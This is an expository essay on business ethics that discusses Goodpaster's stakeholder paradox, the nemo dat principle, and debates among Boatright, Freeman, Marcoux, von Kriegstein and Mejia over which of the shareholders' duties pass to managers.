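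The principle also avoids a problem with giving outsiders' losses a fixed weight. Under that method, good publicity could turn the flood wall from an optional gift into a duty to the townspeople. Suppose the wall would bring the firm $9 million in new business. The return from fitting the filter and building the wall would rise from −16 to −7, which is better than −8. The manager should then build the wall because it is a good investment for the shareholders, and the townspeople would have no complaint if she didn't. If the firm no longer faced fines or lost sales from the dust, the return from leaving out the filter would rise from −3 to 0, but she would still have to fit it.

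Although the shareholders cannot add an act to *P*, the neighbours sometimes can. Suppose the dust did only $4 million of damage, all of it to crops, and the farmers freely agreed to put up with it for $4.5 million. Including $3 million in fines and lost sales, the firm's total cost would be $7.5 million, which is less than the cost of the filter. The manager could then leave out the filter without wronging the farmers, and her duty to the shareholders would give her a reason to do so.

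The Cato Institute's *Business Ethics Gone Wrong* argues that management for stakeholders discourages people from buying shares, because shareholders bear the same risk of loss but can expect less of the gain. That is a serious problem for multi-fiduciary management, but investors lose much less under the nemo dat principle. They keep whatever is left after the firm has avoided wronging people, and give up only profits that they had no moral permission to earn directly.

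This might still cost owners a great deal. A factory that is profitable only because it poisons people may have to close. But its owner would have had to close it if he had managed it himself, so hiring a manager has not made him worse off.

### Duties that are not fiduciary

Goodpaster concluded that managers have real duties to all stakeholders, but a fiduciary duty only to shareholders. According to *The Stakeholder Paradox*, he conceded that managers may never have promised customers, employees or suppliers a return on investment. Managers still have "extra-legal obligations not to injure, lie to or cheat these stakeholders", whether or not meeting those obligations benefits shareholders.

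By using the word "extra-legal," Goodpaster goes beyond the narrower version of Friedman's doctrine, since his list forbids ruining a family's well even if no statute does.

The duties on his list are much less demanding than fiduciary duties. Suppose a customer comes to buy a car, and the manager of the dealership knows that a rival across the road sells the same model for $1,000 less. She must not tell him that the brakes are sound when they are faulty. But she does not have to send him to the rival, as she would if he had hired her to find the best deal. She must also warn her mechanics about asbestos in the workshop, but she can bargain with them over their wages.

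On Goodpaster's view, the manager must tell the customer about the brakes because he could be killed, even if he could never sue. Her respect for him does not depend on profit, so the view is not strategic synthesis. She can also owe him the truth without becoming his agent, so it is not multi-fiduciary synthesis either.

Mejia therefore counts Goodpaster as a defender of shareholder primacy, although a very demanding one. On Mejia's reading, the manager still works for the shareholders, but her moral obligations to outsiders are the same as theirs. Goodpaster's principle is narrower than this. Under it, shareholders cannot authorise an act that they may not do themselves, but it is unclear whether a manager must also do every good deed that morality asks of the shareholders. The owner's freedom to keep the money for the flood wall thus needs a separate argument about whether duties such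 as charity pass to managers.

Goodpaster applied his distinction to General Motors, which in the early 1980s wanted to replace two plants in Detroit with a new assembly plant. The site was in Poletown, a residential neighbourhood, and the project required clearing about 500 acres. Closing the old plants would also put people out of work. Goodpaster thought most people would agree that General Motors had an obligation to take the interests of the people of Detroit and Poletown seriously, but that this was not a fiduciary obligation.

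If General Motors had been a fiduciary for the residents of Poletown, its managers would have had to ask what use of the land would serve the residents best. The answer might have been to leave the neighbourhood alone, or perhaps to build a park. But the company had no obligation to plan the neighbourhood for its residents, so its managers could look for a site that suited the company.

But the managers could not use just any means to get the land. If a company had no other site in mind, its threat to build in another state unless the city gave it the land would be a lie. The shareholders could not make that lie permissible by hiring somebody else to tell it. If a demolition crew could save $1 million by knocking down houses full of asbestos while families still lived next door, the managers would have to spend the extra $1 million or wait until the families had left.

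The clearance is a harder case. A shareholder who wanted to build a garage could not force the family next door to sell their house, even at a generous price. Neither could General Motors, but the city could, and it used compulsory purchase to acquire land in Poletown. If moving people who wanted to stay was permissible, the permission must have come from the city's authority and from whatever justified its use. Under the nemo dat principle, it could not have come from the shareholders' wishes, but the principle does not settle whether the city was right.

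### When does a harm wrong somebody?

The old Detroit plants raise a different difficulty, because a company may sometimes harm people without wronging them. Suppose closing a plant would save the shareholders $5 million and cost its workers $20 million in lost wages, the same figures as in the filter case. Someone who weighed the dollars impartially would treat the two acts alike, but many people think a company may close a plant to save money even though it may not poison its neighbours to do so.

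One way to defend this is to imagine a woman who owns a small bakery and decides to retire. Her two assistants lose their jobs and may have trouble finding others. Yet she does not seem to wrong them by closing, provided she pays what she owes and perhaps gives them reasonable notice. If she may close the bakery herself, the nemo dat principle gives no reason against her agent closing it for her.

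The comparison leaves open whether the company owes its workers more than wages. The company may have encouraged them to buy houses near the plant by assuring them their jobs were safe. It may be the only large employer in town, or it may be closing a profitable plant to earn slightly more elsewhere. Some people will think these facts give the workers a claim to compensation or retraining, and others will think the company only ever owed them wages. The two sides disagree about whether closing the plant without compensation belongs in *P*. Both can accept the nemo dat principle, and a manager who accepts it still needs to know which side is right.

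Competition raises the same problem. If the bakery cuts its prices and takes all the customers from a shop across the street, the other owner may lose his livelihood, but most people would not say that she has wronged him. Von Kriegstein criticises Goodpaster for suggesting that managers simply inherit the moral duties of everyday life, when those duties may change in a competitive market. This criticism does not undermine the nemo dat principle, which von Kriegstein also relies on. The criticism shows that we need to know what shareholders may do *as competitors* before we can say what their managers may do.

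Risk also poses a difficulty for the principle. A firm that sends out a thousand delivery vans can be fairly sure that one of them will eventually hit somebody, however carefully it trains the drivers. If every act that might injure a person wronged that person, the firm could not permissibly deliver anything, and a shareholder could not permissibly drive to the shops. Some risks must therefore be permissible. The nemo dat principle implies that shareholders cannot make a risk acceptable by asking a manager to take it for them, but it does not settle how many accidents are too many.

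Goodpaster did not think every paradox needs a solution. *In Defense of a Paradox*, his 1994 reply with Holloran to criticism from John Boatright, described the stakeholder paradox as a limitation on practical reason that we need not necessarily lament. Boatright had doubted that the relationship between managers and shareholders was ethically special in the way the paradox assumed, a more basic objection than one about where to draw the line between harming people and wronging them.

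## Whether the paradox is real

The stakeholder paradox depends on managers having a special duty to shareholders. If managers owe them no more than they owe anybody else, an investor has no particular right to complain when her money is spent on a flood wall, and it is no longer clear why such gifts would be illegitimate. In an October 1994 exchange in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, the business ethicist John Boatright and Freeman both denied that there was a paradox, while Goodpaster and Thomas Holloran defended it.

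### Ownership, contract and public policy

People usually think shareholders are special either because they own the company or because managers have a contract with them or act as their agents. In *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation* (1994), Boatright argued that neither reason is good enough. He associated the appeal to agency with Goodpaster, who had rejected multi-fiduciary management because he thought the fiduciary character of managers' relationship with shareholders made it "ethically different".

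Von Kriegstein (2015), in *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology*, explains why both reasons assume what they ought to prove. Owning something means having a bundle of rights over it, and owning shares brings a different bundle from owning a car. So if shareholders own the company, it follows only that they have some bundle of rights. The two sides dispute whether that bundle includes a right to the managers' exclusive loyalty.

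The appeal to contract has a similar weakness. Executives' employment contracts and company charters seldom mention maximising profit, so a promise to do so would have to be implicit. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that people invest expecting returns to come first. Von Kriegstein replies that this expectation needs some basis, and that courts have been reluctant to enforce it. He concedes that if there were an independent reason for managers to put shareholders first, the contract might strengthen it.

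Boatright concluded that the duty to shareholders rests on public policy, because society makes managers answer to shareholders in the expectation that companies will work better for everyone that way. He thought two law professors had established this in the 1930s. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard argued in a 1932 article that corporate managers should consider workers, customers and the public as well as investors. Adolf Berle of Columbia replied that loosening the duty to shareholders would be dangerous until somebody had worked out an enforceable duty to replace it, because managers would otherwise have great power and answer to nobody.

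Berle did not base this on the shareholders' rights as owners. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which he published that year with the economist Gardiner Means, he argued that shareholders had given up control of their companies and so had a weaker claim to have the companies run solely for their benefit. Dodd and Berle disagreed about whom managers should serve, but both based their answers on what would be good for society.

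Boatright thought this also showed that Goodpaster's solution was inadequate. Under that solution, the nemo dat principle means that shareholders cannot give a manager permission to leave out the filter, and her special duty to them means that she may not build the flood wall. Boatright's argument threatens only the part about the wall. If the duty rests on policy, whether she may build the wall depends on whether society does better when managers can make such gifts. Perhaps it does not, for the reason that worried Berle. The manager should then refuse because the rule against such gifts is useful, rather than because investors are special.

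None of this helps a manager who wants to leave out the filter. She needs a duty to investors strong enough to override what she owes the neighbours, and Boatright has given her a weaker one. She would be using a rule that society adopted for everyone's benefit to justify doing $20 million of harm to save $5 million. She might answer that a good rule can have bad results in a particular case. But society could instead require managers to serve shareholders without poisoning anyone, and it is hard to believe that it would do worse under that rule.

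Boatright's view changes the argument from delegation, whose first premise was that the manager's authority comes from the shareholders. If her authority comes from legislatures and courts, she might look to them for permission too, as a prison guard does. The shareholders would still have no permission to give her, and she would have to justify herself by pointing to the law instead of her investors.

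### A paradox worth keeping

Goodpaster and Holloran answered Boatright on legal and moral grounds. They drew on the American Law Institute's principles of corporate governance, which set limits on a company's pursuit of its economic objective. *In Defense of a Paradox* describes the legal and ethical limits as "constraints on the objective, not further objectives".

A constraint against harming the neighbours requires the filter, but it does not make their welfare a second goal, which would also require the flood wall. Goodpaster and Holloran could therefore accept that ethics limits what managers do for shareholders without accepting that managers work for everybody.

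Another contribution to the same issue, Langtry's *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* (1994), distinguishes "pure" stockholder theories from "tinged" ones. Roughly, a theory is tinged if it lets other moral obligations limit what managers do for stockholders. Langtry argues that Evan and Freeman had not given adequate reasons to prefer their theory to a tinged one. Many of the best counterexamples to shareholder primacy, including the filter, apply only to the pure version.

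Goodpaster and Holloran were also cautious about relying on public policy. They welcomed a similar caution in *Centesimus Annus*, Pope John Paul II's 1991 encyclical, which approves of a market economy only if the law keeps it in the service of human freedom as a whole. Their hesitation to rest the duty to investors on policy alone is understandable, because a manager who secretly spends a retired teacher's savings on the flood wall seems to wrong the teacher, and not just to break a useful rule.

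But Boatright can agree with this. Whether a country drives on the left or the right is a matter of policy, and either would work. A driver who ignores the rule and hits a cyclist still wrongs the cyclist. Policy often determines what people may expect from each other, and someone who then fails to meet those expectations may wrong a particular person. The teacher's complaint is therefore compatible with either account of where the duty comes from.

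Goodpaster and Holloran wrote that some paradoxes are "better preserved from rather than guided toward resolution". They cited the philosopher Thomas Nagel on a puzzle about moral constraints in general. Suppose a manager could stop a rival firm from poisoning two wells, but only by poisoning one herself. Most people think she must not do it, which is strange if ruined wells are what matters, since fewer would be ruined if she did. Nagel thought that our respect for other people depends on what *we* would be doing to them, and that it should not give way to a concern that ignores whose act it is.

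The stakeholder paradox has a similar source. From an impartial view, the shareholders and the neighbours matter equally, and a dollar counts the same whoever has it. But the manager has taken charge of the shareholders' money and is blowing dust over the neighbours' crops, so from her position she owes the two groups different things. Nobody has found a single scale for comparing these two views, and we would probably lose something if we gave up either.

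Goodpaster could consistently say this three years after offering a solution, because the nemo dat principle only has to stop the manager from treating loyalty as a permission. It doesn't have to explain how loyalty to some people and equal respect for everyone fit into one theory. If a paradox is a demand to do the impossible, the principle removes it from the filter case. If it is a lasting tension between two kinds of moral concern, it remains, and Goodpaster and Holloran were probably right that a manager who stopped feeling it would be a worse manager.

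### Freeman's Separation Thesis

Freeman thought the paradox came from a mistaken way of talking, which he called the Separation Thesis. This is the assumption that we can discuss business decisions without discussing ethics, and ethics without discussing business. *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* summarises it as "business is business and ethics is ethics". Freeman regarded this assumption as the greatest obstacle to moral decision making in organisations. He also thought it suited academics in both subjects.

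Goodpaster left himself open to this charge by describing one way of managing as business without ethics and another as ethics without business, as if a manager could have either by itself. If Freeman is right, strategic synthesis already includes an ethical view, which is that the neighbours' illnesses matter only to the extent that they affect profits. We can then ask its defenders to justify that view.

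Freeman later defended this idea against Joakim Sandberg, who had distinguished nine possible meanings of the Separation Thesis. In the ninth, business differs from ethics at least as much as descriptions differ from judgements about what is good or right. Sandberg found that version acceptable, but Harris and Freeman (2008) argued in *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis* that it was the one to reject, because facts and values are too entangled to separate. Calling a man cruel, for example, both describes and condemns him. They also asked whether a firm that gives someone a job has provided economic value or moral value.

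The case against treating the language of business as neutral is a good one. If a finance textbook describes profit as a firm's only objective, its readers may absorb a moral opinion that nobody has argued for. But we can still usefully distinguish factual questions from moral ones, even when the two are entangled. A chemist can measure how much dust from a factory falls on a farmer's field without knowing whether the farmer agreed to it, and we need to know both before we can tell whether the factory wrongs him.

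The paradox does not need the Separation Thesis. We can state it entirely in moral terms. The neighbours have a claim to clean air, the investors have a claim that the manager not give their money away, and it is hard to see what general account of her duties respects both. Similarly, a mother who has promised to take her son to the cinema and then learns that her sister is ill has two claims to consider, but this does not mean she separates family from ethics. Freeman credited his colleague Patricia Werhane with pointing out that Goodpaster, given his own view of the corporation as a moral agent, had no need to accept the thesis, but Freeman took the paradox as evidence that Goodpaster had accepted it anyway.

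If anything, this dispute strengthens the nemo dat principle. A manager who tells the neighbours that the dust was "a business decision" is suggesting that ordinary moral claims do not apply to decisions made in her office. Freeman denies that any place is exempt from those claims. If he is right, shareholders cannot escape what they owe the neighbours by moving the decision from their own gardens to a boardroom.

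Freeman would say that the principle requires too little. *A Fiduciary Argument Against Stakeholder Theory* (2003) quotes him complaining about those who think it enough "to see morality as a side-constraint on the maximization of stockholder wealth". This fairly describes the tinged theories, including Goodpaster's. However, his complaint is that managers have duties beyond the constraints, and a manager who accepted it would still need the filter.

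### Vulnerable investors

Boatright's critics needed a moral reason for the duty to shareholders that did not depend on ownership, contract or policy. In *A Fiduciary Argument Against Stakeholder Theory*, Alexei Marcoux based one on vulnerability. He began with people who plainly need a fiduciary, such as patients, legal clients and children with guardians. According to von Kriegstein, Marcoux thought these people are vulnerable in two ways. They have handed over control, so someone else can do damage they cannot easily undo. They also lack information, because the person handling their affairs soon knows more about those affairs than they do and usually decides what to tell them.

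On this account, a person can be vulnerable without being ignorant or weak. Even the best lawyer is vulnerable to the lawyer she hires, once he reads the letters and speaks to the judge. Marcoux argued that shareholders are in the same position. They cannot withdraw their money at will, and the managers who control it know far more than they do about how well it is managed.

Selling gives a shareholder little protection, as David Friedman explains in *Controlling Corporations*. If Steve Jobs had announced that Apple would never pay another dividend and would from then on serve only its employees and customers, a shareholder could have sold, but presumably for very little, since buyers would have heard the announcement too. Boatright's notes record a related point by the economist Oliver Williamson, that shareholders as a class cannot get out by selling, even though a single investor can.

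Marcoux concluded from this that a manager cannot be a fiduciary for every group. He argued that a fiduciary must be partial, putting her beneficiary's interests ahead of both her own and those of third parties. If she put them ahead of only her own, she would have no special relationship with the beneficiary, just an altruistic commitment to the world at large. Nobody can be partial to every group in this way, because that would mean putting each one ahead of all the others. But Marcoux held that a manager must still be a fiduciary for the shareholders, because their vulnerability gives them a right to one.

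Marcoux does not think that partiality excuses wronging third parties, such as the neighbours. He notes that a fiduciary "cannot steal from another for the benefit of the beneficiary", and allows that managers may have extensive obligations to other stakeholders, which limit how they may pursue the shareholders' interests.

A divorce shows how both can be true. If a husband and wife each want the house, the wife's lawyer should try to get it for her, but she may not forge the deed. The husband's *interest* in the house comes second for the lawyer, but he also has a *claim* against fraud, which his wife's vulnerability doesn't cancel. In the same way, a manager can put the shareholders' interest in higher profits ahead of the townspeople's interest in a flood wall, while respecting the neighbours' claim not to breathe dust from her company. Even Marcoux's duty, the strongest that anyone in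 this debate defends, doesn't permit managers to wrong outsiders.

In his notes, he also raises a difficulty for his opponents that the nemo dat principle avoids. Stakeholder theorists, he says, direct their theory at companies with publicly traded shares. They might object when such a company closes a plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, without properly considering its workers. If the managers had first taken the company private, the theory would apparently give the theorists no grounds to object, although the workers would be no better off. Under the nemo dat principle, what owners can permit does not depend on how many of them there are or on the firm's legal form.

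Von Kriegstein accepts that shareholders are vulnerable in the ways Marcoux describes, but argues that other people are too. If he is right, Marcoux's argument leads to three claims that cause trouble together:

- Nobody can be a loyal fiduciary to more than one party.
- A manager must be a fiduciary to those who are vulnerable to her through lack of control and information.
- Some employees, suppliers and others are vulnerable to her in this way, as well as the shareholders.

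All three could be true, but a manager in that position would have duties she could not fulfil. We would normally blame her for getting into it, as we would blame a lawyer who agreed to represent both sides in a lawsuit.

Marcoux denied the third claim. He thought stakeholders other than shareholders have complete or nearly complete contracts. An employee notices when her pay does not arrive, or when a doctor refuses to treat her because she lacks the promised insurance, and she can then go to court. But a shareholder's contract cannot list everything that managers should do with his money.

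This works for wages, but not for everything an employee entrusts to a firm. A technician might spend two years learning to run a machine that no other factory uses, accepting lower pay while she learns because the firm has told her that people who master the machine usually become supervisors. No contract could say exactly what the firm must do if the market changes, the machine becomes obsolete or the firm finds a more capable technician. She has to trust the managers, who know more than she does about whether they are treating her fairly. On Marcoux's premises, they would owe her a fiduciary duty that conflicts with the one they owe shareholders, so they should never have made her the offer.

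Von Kriegstein thinks this is absurd, because firms make such offers all the time, often without harming anyone. He also argues that Marcoux comes close to implying that it is immoral to employ anyone, since economists explain that firms hire employees, instead of buying each piece of work from contractors, largely because nobody can write a complete contract for labour.

Marcoux could give up the first claim and allow a fiduciary to serve several people, as parents are loyal to more than one child. But then managers could be fiduciaries for all the stakeholders, which he wanted to rule out. Or he could say that fiduciary duties are owed only to whoever is *most* vulnerable. Von Kriegstein asks us to imagine a doctor who tells his patient that her insurance company is more vulnerable than she is, and that he will look after its interests from now on. Few people who thought vulnerability created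 the duty would accept that.

His own diagnosis is that vulnerability requires a fiduciary only when people cannot avoid it. A sick woman can change doctors, but she will be vulnerable to the next one as well. An investor who dislikes depending on managers can buy the company's bonds, which promise fixed payments. This seems right but incomplete, because people can also acquire strong duties to those who choose to depend on them. If I offer to look after your dog while you are away, I must feed it because I said I would, even though you could have stayed at home. If the investor's case is like this one, managers' duties depend on what they have promised, and we cannot settle that by pointing to the investor's vulnerability.

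Marcoux reasonably asked why the firm should be run on behalf of employees and suppliers, even if they are vulnerable, when it might be enough to give them notice before closing a plant, or severance pay. Von Kriegstein observes that we can ask the same about shareholders. Perhaps their exposure entitles them only to honest accounts and protection from theft. He doubts that any feature could justify a sharp line between shareholders and everybody else, since a retired engineer with $500 in an index fund has less at stake in a factory than a technician who works there. He concludes, as Boatright had, that the best remaining argument for shareholder primacy is the one from public policy.

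The nemo dat principle does not depend on either von Kriegstein or Marcoux being right. If Marcoux is right, managers have a strong reason to favour shareholders, but only within limits he accepts. If von Kriegstein is right, they have less reason to do so than Marcoux thought, and so a weaker case for harming outsiders on shareholders' behalf.

### Two provisos

Goodpaster agreed with Marcoux about the source of the duty to shareholders, but by then he no longer thought that this duty, or the duties to other stakeholders, was final. In 2002 he had published an article with Maines and Rovang subtitled "Beyond Paradox to Practicality". In 2010 he wrote a short piece for the twentieth anniversary of *Business Ethics Quarterly*, "Business Ethics: Two Moral Provisos", and he restated the provisos in *Human Dignity and the Common Good* (Goodpaster 2017). Under the Shareholder Proviso, the fiduciary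 duty to shareholders is provisional because obligations to employees, customers, suppliers, communities and the environment limit it. Under the Stakeholder Proviso, responsibilities to stakeholders are also provisional, because attending to stakeholders is not enough to make a decision ethical, even if it is necessary.

The Shareholder Proviso is close to what he said in 1991. The Stakeholder Proviso is newer, and the nemo dat principle helps explain why we need it. Suppose the dust did the neighbours only $4 million of damage and the firm faced no fines or lost sales. A multi-fiduciary manager who counted every dollar equally would leave out the $8 million filter, and the workers, customers and investors might all be pleased. But if the neighbours have not agreed to the dust and nobody compensates them, they still have a complaint, because a large group of stakeholders cannot give the manager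 permission to wrong a small one, just as shareholders cannot.

In 2022, Goodpaster also wrote of his alarm at business leaders who, as he saw it, had substituted political partisanship for conscience. Milton Friedman had feared that executives would use other people's money to get what they could not win at the ballot box. Goodpaster had once found this fear a bit excessive, but now thought it almost prophetic. An executive who takes up a cause because her customers or staff demand it may be responding to stakeholders, but she has not yet shown that the cause is good.

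Goodpaster looked for something more basic beneath the two sets of duties. He thought that managers must protect shareholders because shareholders are vulnerable, and that we must protect the vulnerable because of their dignity as human beings. He was tempted to call this respect for the poor, but saw the irony of applying that phrase to wealthy investors, so he called them "exposed" instead. He thought that concern for other stakeholders rests on the common good, by which he meant the good of each whole person and of all persons together.

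Von Kriegstein's objections apply to the step from vulnerability to a fiduciary duty, whatever foundation we give it. But if Goodpaster is right about the foundation, it would be very strange for the duty to investors to allow a manager to poison people. The neighbours also have dignity, and they are at least as exposed, since they never chose to be involved with the factory. A manager who harmed them for the shareholders' sake would be violating the value on which her duty to the shareholders is based.

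Goodpaster called the unbalanced pursuit of a purpose "teleopathy". One of his examples came from Bowen McCoy, a businessman whose climbing party in the Himalayas came across a Hindu holy man in trouble. McCoy later feared that his decisions on the climb had led to the man's death. Getting over the mountain was a legitimate aim, and so is earning a return for investors. The danger is that a manager attends to that return so closely that she stops noticing anyone else.

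The 2017 article is also more hopeful about the paradox than Goodpaster and Holloran were. It suggests that thinking about dignity and the common good may resolve the tension between shareholders and stakeholders, and may be the only thing that can. This seems optimistic, because people who agree that everyone has dignity can still disagree about how much of the investors' money should go to the town.

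Goodpaster holds that companies have a partial responsibility for problems they cannot solve alone, such as poverty and environmental damage, and should try to work on them with governments, charities and others, unless these partners prove unwilling or unable. Under his 1991 view, the manager in his example could refuse to build the flood wall because she was not the townspeople's fiduciary. Under the view he held by 2022, she might have had to do her part if the town and the state had offered to share the work.

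## Which of the shareholders' duties pass to managers

Under the nemo dat principle, a manager gains no extra freedom by working for shareholders, but she might gain extra duties. Suppose the factory's shareholders ought to help people in need, as most of us think everyone should. Must the manager fulfill that duty for them by spending $8 million on the flood wall? Mejia argues that some of the shareholders' duties always pass to her, while others, including charity, usually remain with the shareholders.

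### Duties with and without latitude

Mejia calls an obligation nonelective if we must meet it on every occasion, as with the duty not to kill an innocent person or hold anyone as a slave. A discretionary obligation also binds everyone, but each person has some latitude about when and how to meet it, and may decide partly by her own inclinations. Someone who spends Saturday with friends instead of at a food bank has done nothing wrong. But if she never helped anyone in her life, she would have failed in a duty, even though she didn't fail on any particular day.

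This distinction is not quite the one between avoiding harm and doing good, because an employer who pays the agreed wages is doing something for her workers but may not skip a month because she would rather help somebody else. Not everyone accepts that some duties leave latitude. A strict utilitarian thinks we must always do whatever produces the most good, and some libertarians think we have no duty of charity at all. Mejia relies on the ordinary view between these, that we must help other people but may also have lives of our own.

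He uses the distinction to sort theories of shareholder primacy into three versions:

- **Minimal** versions require managers to obey the law, keep contracts and avoid deception, theft and coercion. Mejia places Friedman, Hasnas and the philosopher Elaine Sternberg here.
- **Maximal** versions require managers to meet all the moral obligations that shareholders have. Here he places Goodpaster, von Kriegstein, Samuel Mansell, and David Ohreen and Roger Petry.
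- **Encompassing** versions require managers to meet all the shareholders' nonelective obligations, but not always their discretionary ones. This is the view Mejia defends.

Two other business ethicists, Joseph Heath and Nien-hê Hsieh, hold views close to the encompassing version. Mejia does not count Heath's theory as an example of it as it stands, because Heath derives managers' duties directly from the morality of markets, without first asking what the shareholders owe.

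| Version | Must the manager fit the filter if the law permits the dust? | Must she build the flood wall? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No | No |
| Maximal | Yes | She must give to someone, but not necessarily to this town |
| Encompassing | Yes | No, unless the shareholders have asked her to give |

Charity leaves latitude to shareholders, so a manager who takes over their duty presumably takes over the latitude too. That is why the maximal answer, which may look too lenient, lets her pay for a school instead of the wall, as a sole owner could have. Multi-fiduciary management is more demanding because it requires the wall itself.

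### Why nonelective duties pass

Mejia thinks a duty passes from shareholders to their manager if it meets two conditions:

- The duty would bind the shareholders if they ran the business themselves.
- Shareholders who live up to morality would want the manager to discharge it for them.

The second condition concerns what shareholders ought to want, which may differ from what they do want. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have proposed that managers maximise shareholders' welfare, including their moral preferences, instead of the value of their shares. In one of their examples, the head of a tobacco company polls investors on whether to sell to children. Mejia (2021) replied that the investors have no right to sell tobacco to children themselves, so they cannot have an agent do it for them, however they vote. He would still ask shareholders about questions on which reasonable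 people disagree, such as abortion, when the firm's business makes the question unavoidable, as it might for a drug company deciding whether to make an abortion pill.

Nonelective obligations meet both conditions. Shareholders could in theory pay the firm's employees themselves, each sending a small part of every worker's wages, but they hired a manager largely to avoid the trouble of running a business together. And since they all owe the same wages, she doesn't need to account for differences in their tastes or circumstances.

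The argument is even simpler for duties not to harm people. Shareholders could pay the wages themselves while the manager does something else, but they cannot fulfil their duty not to poison the neighbours if she does so on their behalf. Besides, as Mejia accepts, a manager must not murder a competitor whoever she works for, so she hardly needs to inherit that duty from shareholders. Inheritance matters more for duties that arise from the business itself, such as paying its wages and keeping its promises.

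Mejia's main example against the minimal versions is Texaco's oil extraction in Ecuador, which he takes from the business ethicist Denis Arnold. Villagers reported that cattle died with rotted stomachs, crops failed, and fish vanished from the lakes and rivers. Carcinogens contaminated the water that many communities drank and bathed in. By Arnold's account, Texaco had obeyed the law, kept its contracts, and deceived, robbed and coerced nobody, so it had met every demand of the minimal versions. But no decent shareholder running the company himself would think he could do this to people for money. The duty not to do it leaves no latitude, so the managers had it too.

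The villagers have a claim to clean water even if Ecuador's laws don't protect it. A defender of a minimal version could blame those laws and say that the remedy was to change them, and perhaps the country did need better ones. But as Mejia points out, a government may fail to pass a law it should pass, because of corruption or because the law would be hard to enforce.

It is also hard to explain why the minimal versions stop where they do. Levy and Mitschow say that the bans on deception, fraud and illegality recognise the absolute priority of autonomy, which is roughly people's ability to run their own lives. That is a good reason not to trick a farmer into selling his land, but it seems an equally good reason not to poison his water without asking him, since he has no more choice about that than about a fraud he hasn't noticed.

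Hsieh goes further and argues that the duty not to harm can require managers to give help. Some multinational companies profit from bad conditions in the poor countries where they operate, and Hsieh thinks their shareholders owe the people there compensation at least equal to the shareholders' gains. Mejia cites this as another obligation that the minimal versions miss, but he doubts that a duty not to harm can support a whole theory of what managers owe. Fair competition harms rivals but is permissible, and a firm that breaks a promise does wrong even if it harms no one.

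### Why charity usually stays with the shareholders

Mejia counts Goodpaster as a maximal theorist because Goodpaster wrote that a corporation's conscience is "a logical and moral extension of the consciences of its principals". The remark can also be read more narrowly.

Mansell's view is clearer. He follows Kant, who thought that beneficence means making others' happiness one of our own ends. *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?* (Mejia, 2020) quotes his argument that if shareholders have such a duty towards outsiders, then "ipso facto these interests become part of the corporate objective". This seems natural, because managers pursue the shareholders' ends, so if shareholders must include others' happiness among those ends, managers must pursue it too.

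But a manager does not pursue all the shareholders' ends, because she is their agent only in running the business. Shareholders who are parents must look after their children, for example, but that duty does not pass to her. Mejia thinks charity still meets his first condition, at least in a successful firm, because people who grow richer from a business ought to share some of the gains. It usually fails the second, because good shareholders may well want to do their own giving.

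If the company has a million shares, the flood wall costs $8 a share. Suppose one shareholder is a nurse with 500 shares who has fallen behind on her rent, and another is a rich man with 50,000 shares who gives generously to the hospital that treated his daughter. If the manager builds the wall, she spends $4,000 of the nurse's money, though the nurse may have no duty to give anything this year, and $400,000 that the rich man would have given to the hospital. If the manager pays out the $8 million as a dividend instead, the nurse can pay her rent and the rich man can support the hospital.

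Mejia adds that people express themselves morally by choosing whom to help. He borrows an example from the philosopher George Rainbolt, who has an obligation to show his wife that he loves her. The freedom to choose how he does so matters to both of them, because she learns something about his feelings from his choice. She would learn very little from flowers that his employer sent to every employee's spouse.

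The townspeople might object that paying dividends will not get them a wall. Some shareholders will spend the money on holidays, and those who do care about the town can't each build a few feet of wall and hope that the others will do the same. This is a real drawback of leaving charity to individuals. Mejia allows shareholders to avoid it by agreeing to give through the company. His example is the retailer Target, which gives 5 percent of its profits to charity, a policy investors can learn about before they buy shares. The manager may also make gifts that bring in enough business to pay for themselves. Without an agreement or a return, however, she would be guessing what the holders of a million shares want to do with their money. She does not fail in her duty by leaving charity to the shareholders, even though some of them may fail in theirs by spending every dividend on holidays.

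Mejia does not accept Friedman's argument that managers lack the skills for good works. If managers had a duty of charity, giving money away well would be part of the job, and firms would have to hire people who could do it. We therefore cannot infer what the job requires from the skills of current managers.

The philosopher David Rodin had already argued, in *The ownership model of business ethics* (2005), that owners may have moral obligations that their managers lack. Everyone, he thinks, has obligations of justice and obligations to respect rights, and no social arrangement changes these. He calls them minimal obligations. He calls the rest, such as duties of aid and beneficence, maximal, and thinks that an arrangement like the one between owners and managers can affect who has them. (Rodin is sorting duties with these words, whereas Mejia uses them to sort theories.)

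Rodin sought a position between those of Friedman and the philosopher Thomas Pogge. As Rodin reads him, Friedman leaves managers with no moral responsibility except to maximise the owners' returns. Pogge had suggested that arrangements between principals and agents should not alter moral obligations at all. His worry resembles the one about loopholes that supports the nemo dat principle. If a landlord cannot escape his duty to heat his tenants' flats by hiring an agent, why should owners be able to keep a duty of charity out of their company?

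The cases differ because the landlord's tenants end up cold, whereas an owner who receives the $8 million still has both the duty and the money to meet it. According to Mejia, Rodin also holds that managers are accountable to the owners for "the minimal and maximal moral character" of what the firm does, so owners who want the company to be generous can demand it.

This answer works only when the owners can do the good deed without the company. Sometimes they cannot.

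### When only the firm can help

Suppose the river floods the distant town before anyone has built a wall. Three hundred people are on their roofs and the water is rising. The factory did not cause the flood, but it keeps barges a few miles upstream, and no other boats can reach them before morning. Sending the barges would cost the firm $20,000 in fuel and overtime, or two cents a share.

Under a minimal version, the manager has no duty to send the barges. She may even have a duty not to, unless the publicity is worth $20,000. This is very hard to believe. A maximal version gives the right answer, because any shareholder who could send the barges would have a duty to do so. Rodin's model gives a less clear answer, because he says duties of aid may remain with the owners, who have no barges except through the firm.

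Mejia's 2019 article briefly suggests that some duties of rescue are nonelective. His 2020 article explains why, starting from Peter Singer's example of a passerby who can save a drowning child but would muddy her clothes doing it. Nearly everyone agrees that having given to charity last week doesn't entitle her to walk on. Mejia explains this by four features taken together: the child will suffer grave harm, the sacrifice is minor, the passerby is able to help, and nobody else is there to do it.

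He then describes a company with the same four features. An earthquake has left thousands of people in need of blood transfusions. A very profitable multinational can supply the blood cheaply and at little risk, through a network of medical workers who know the country's difficult terrain. No other organisation can do so, and thousands will die without the company's help. Mejia concludes that its manager must help.

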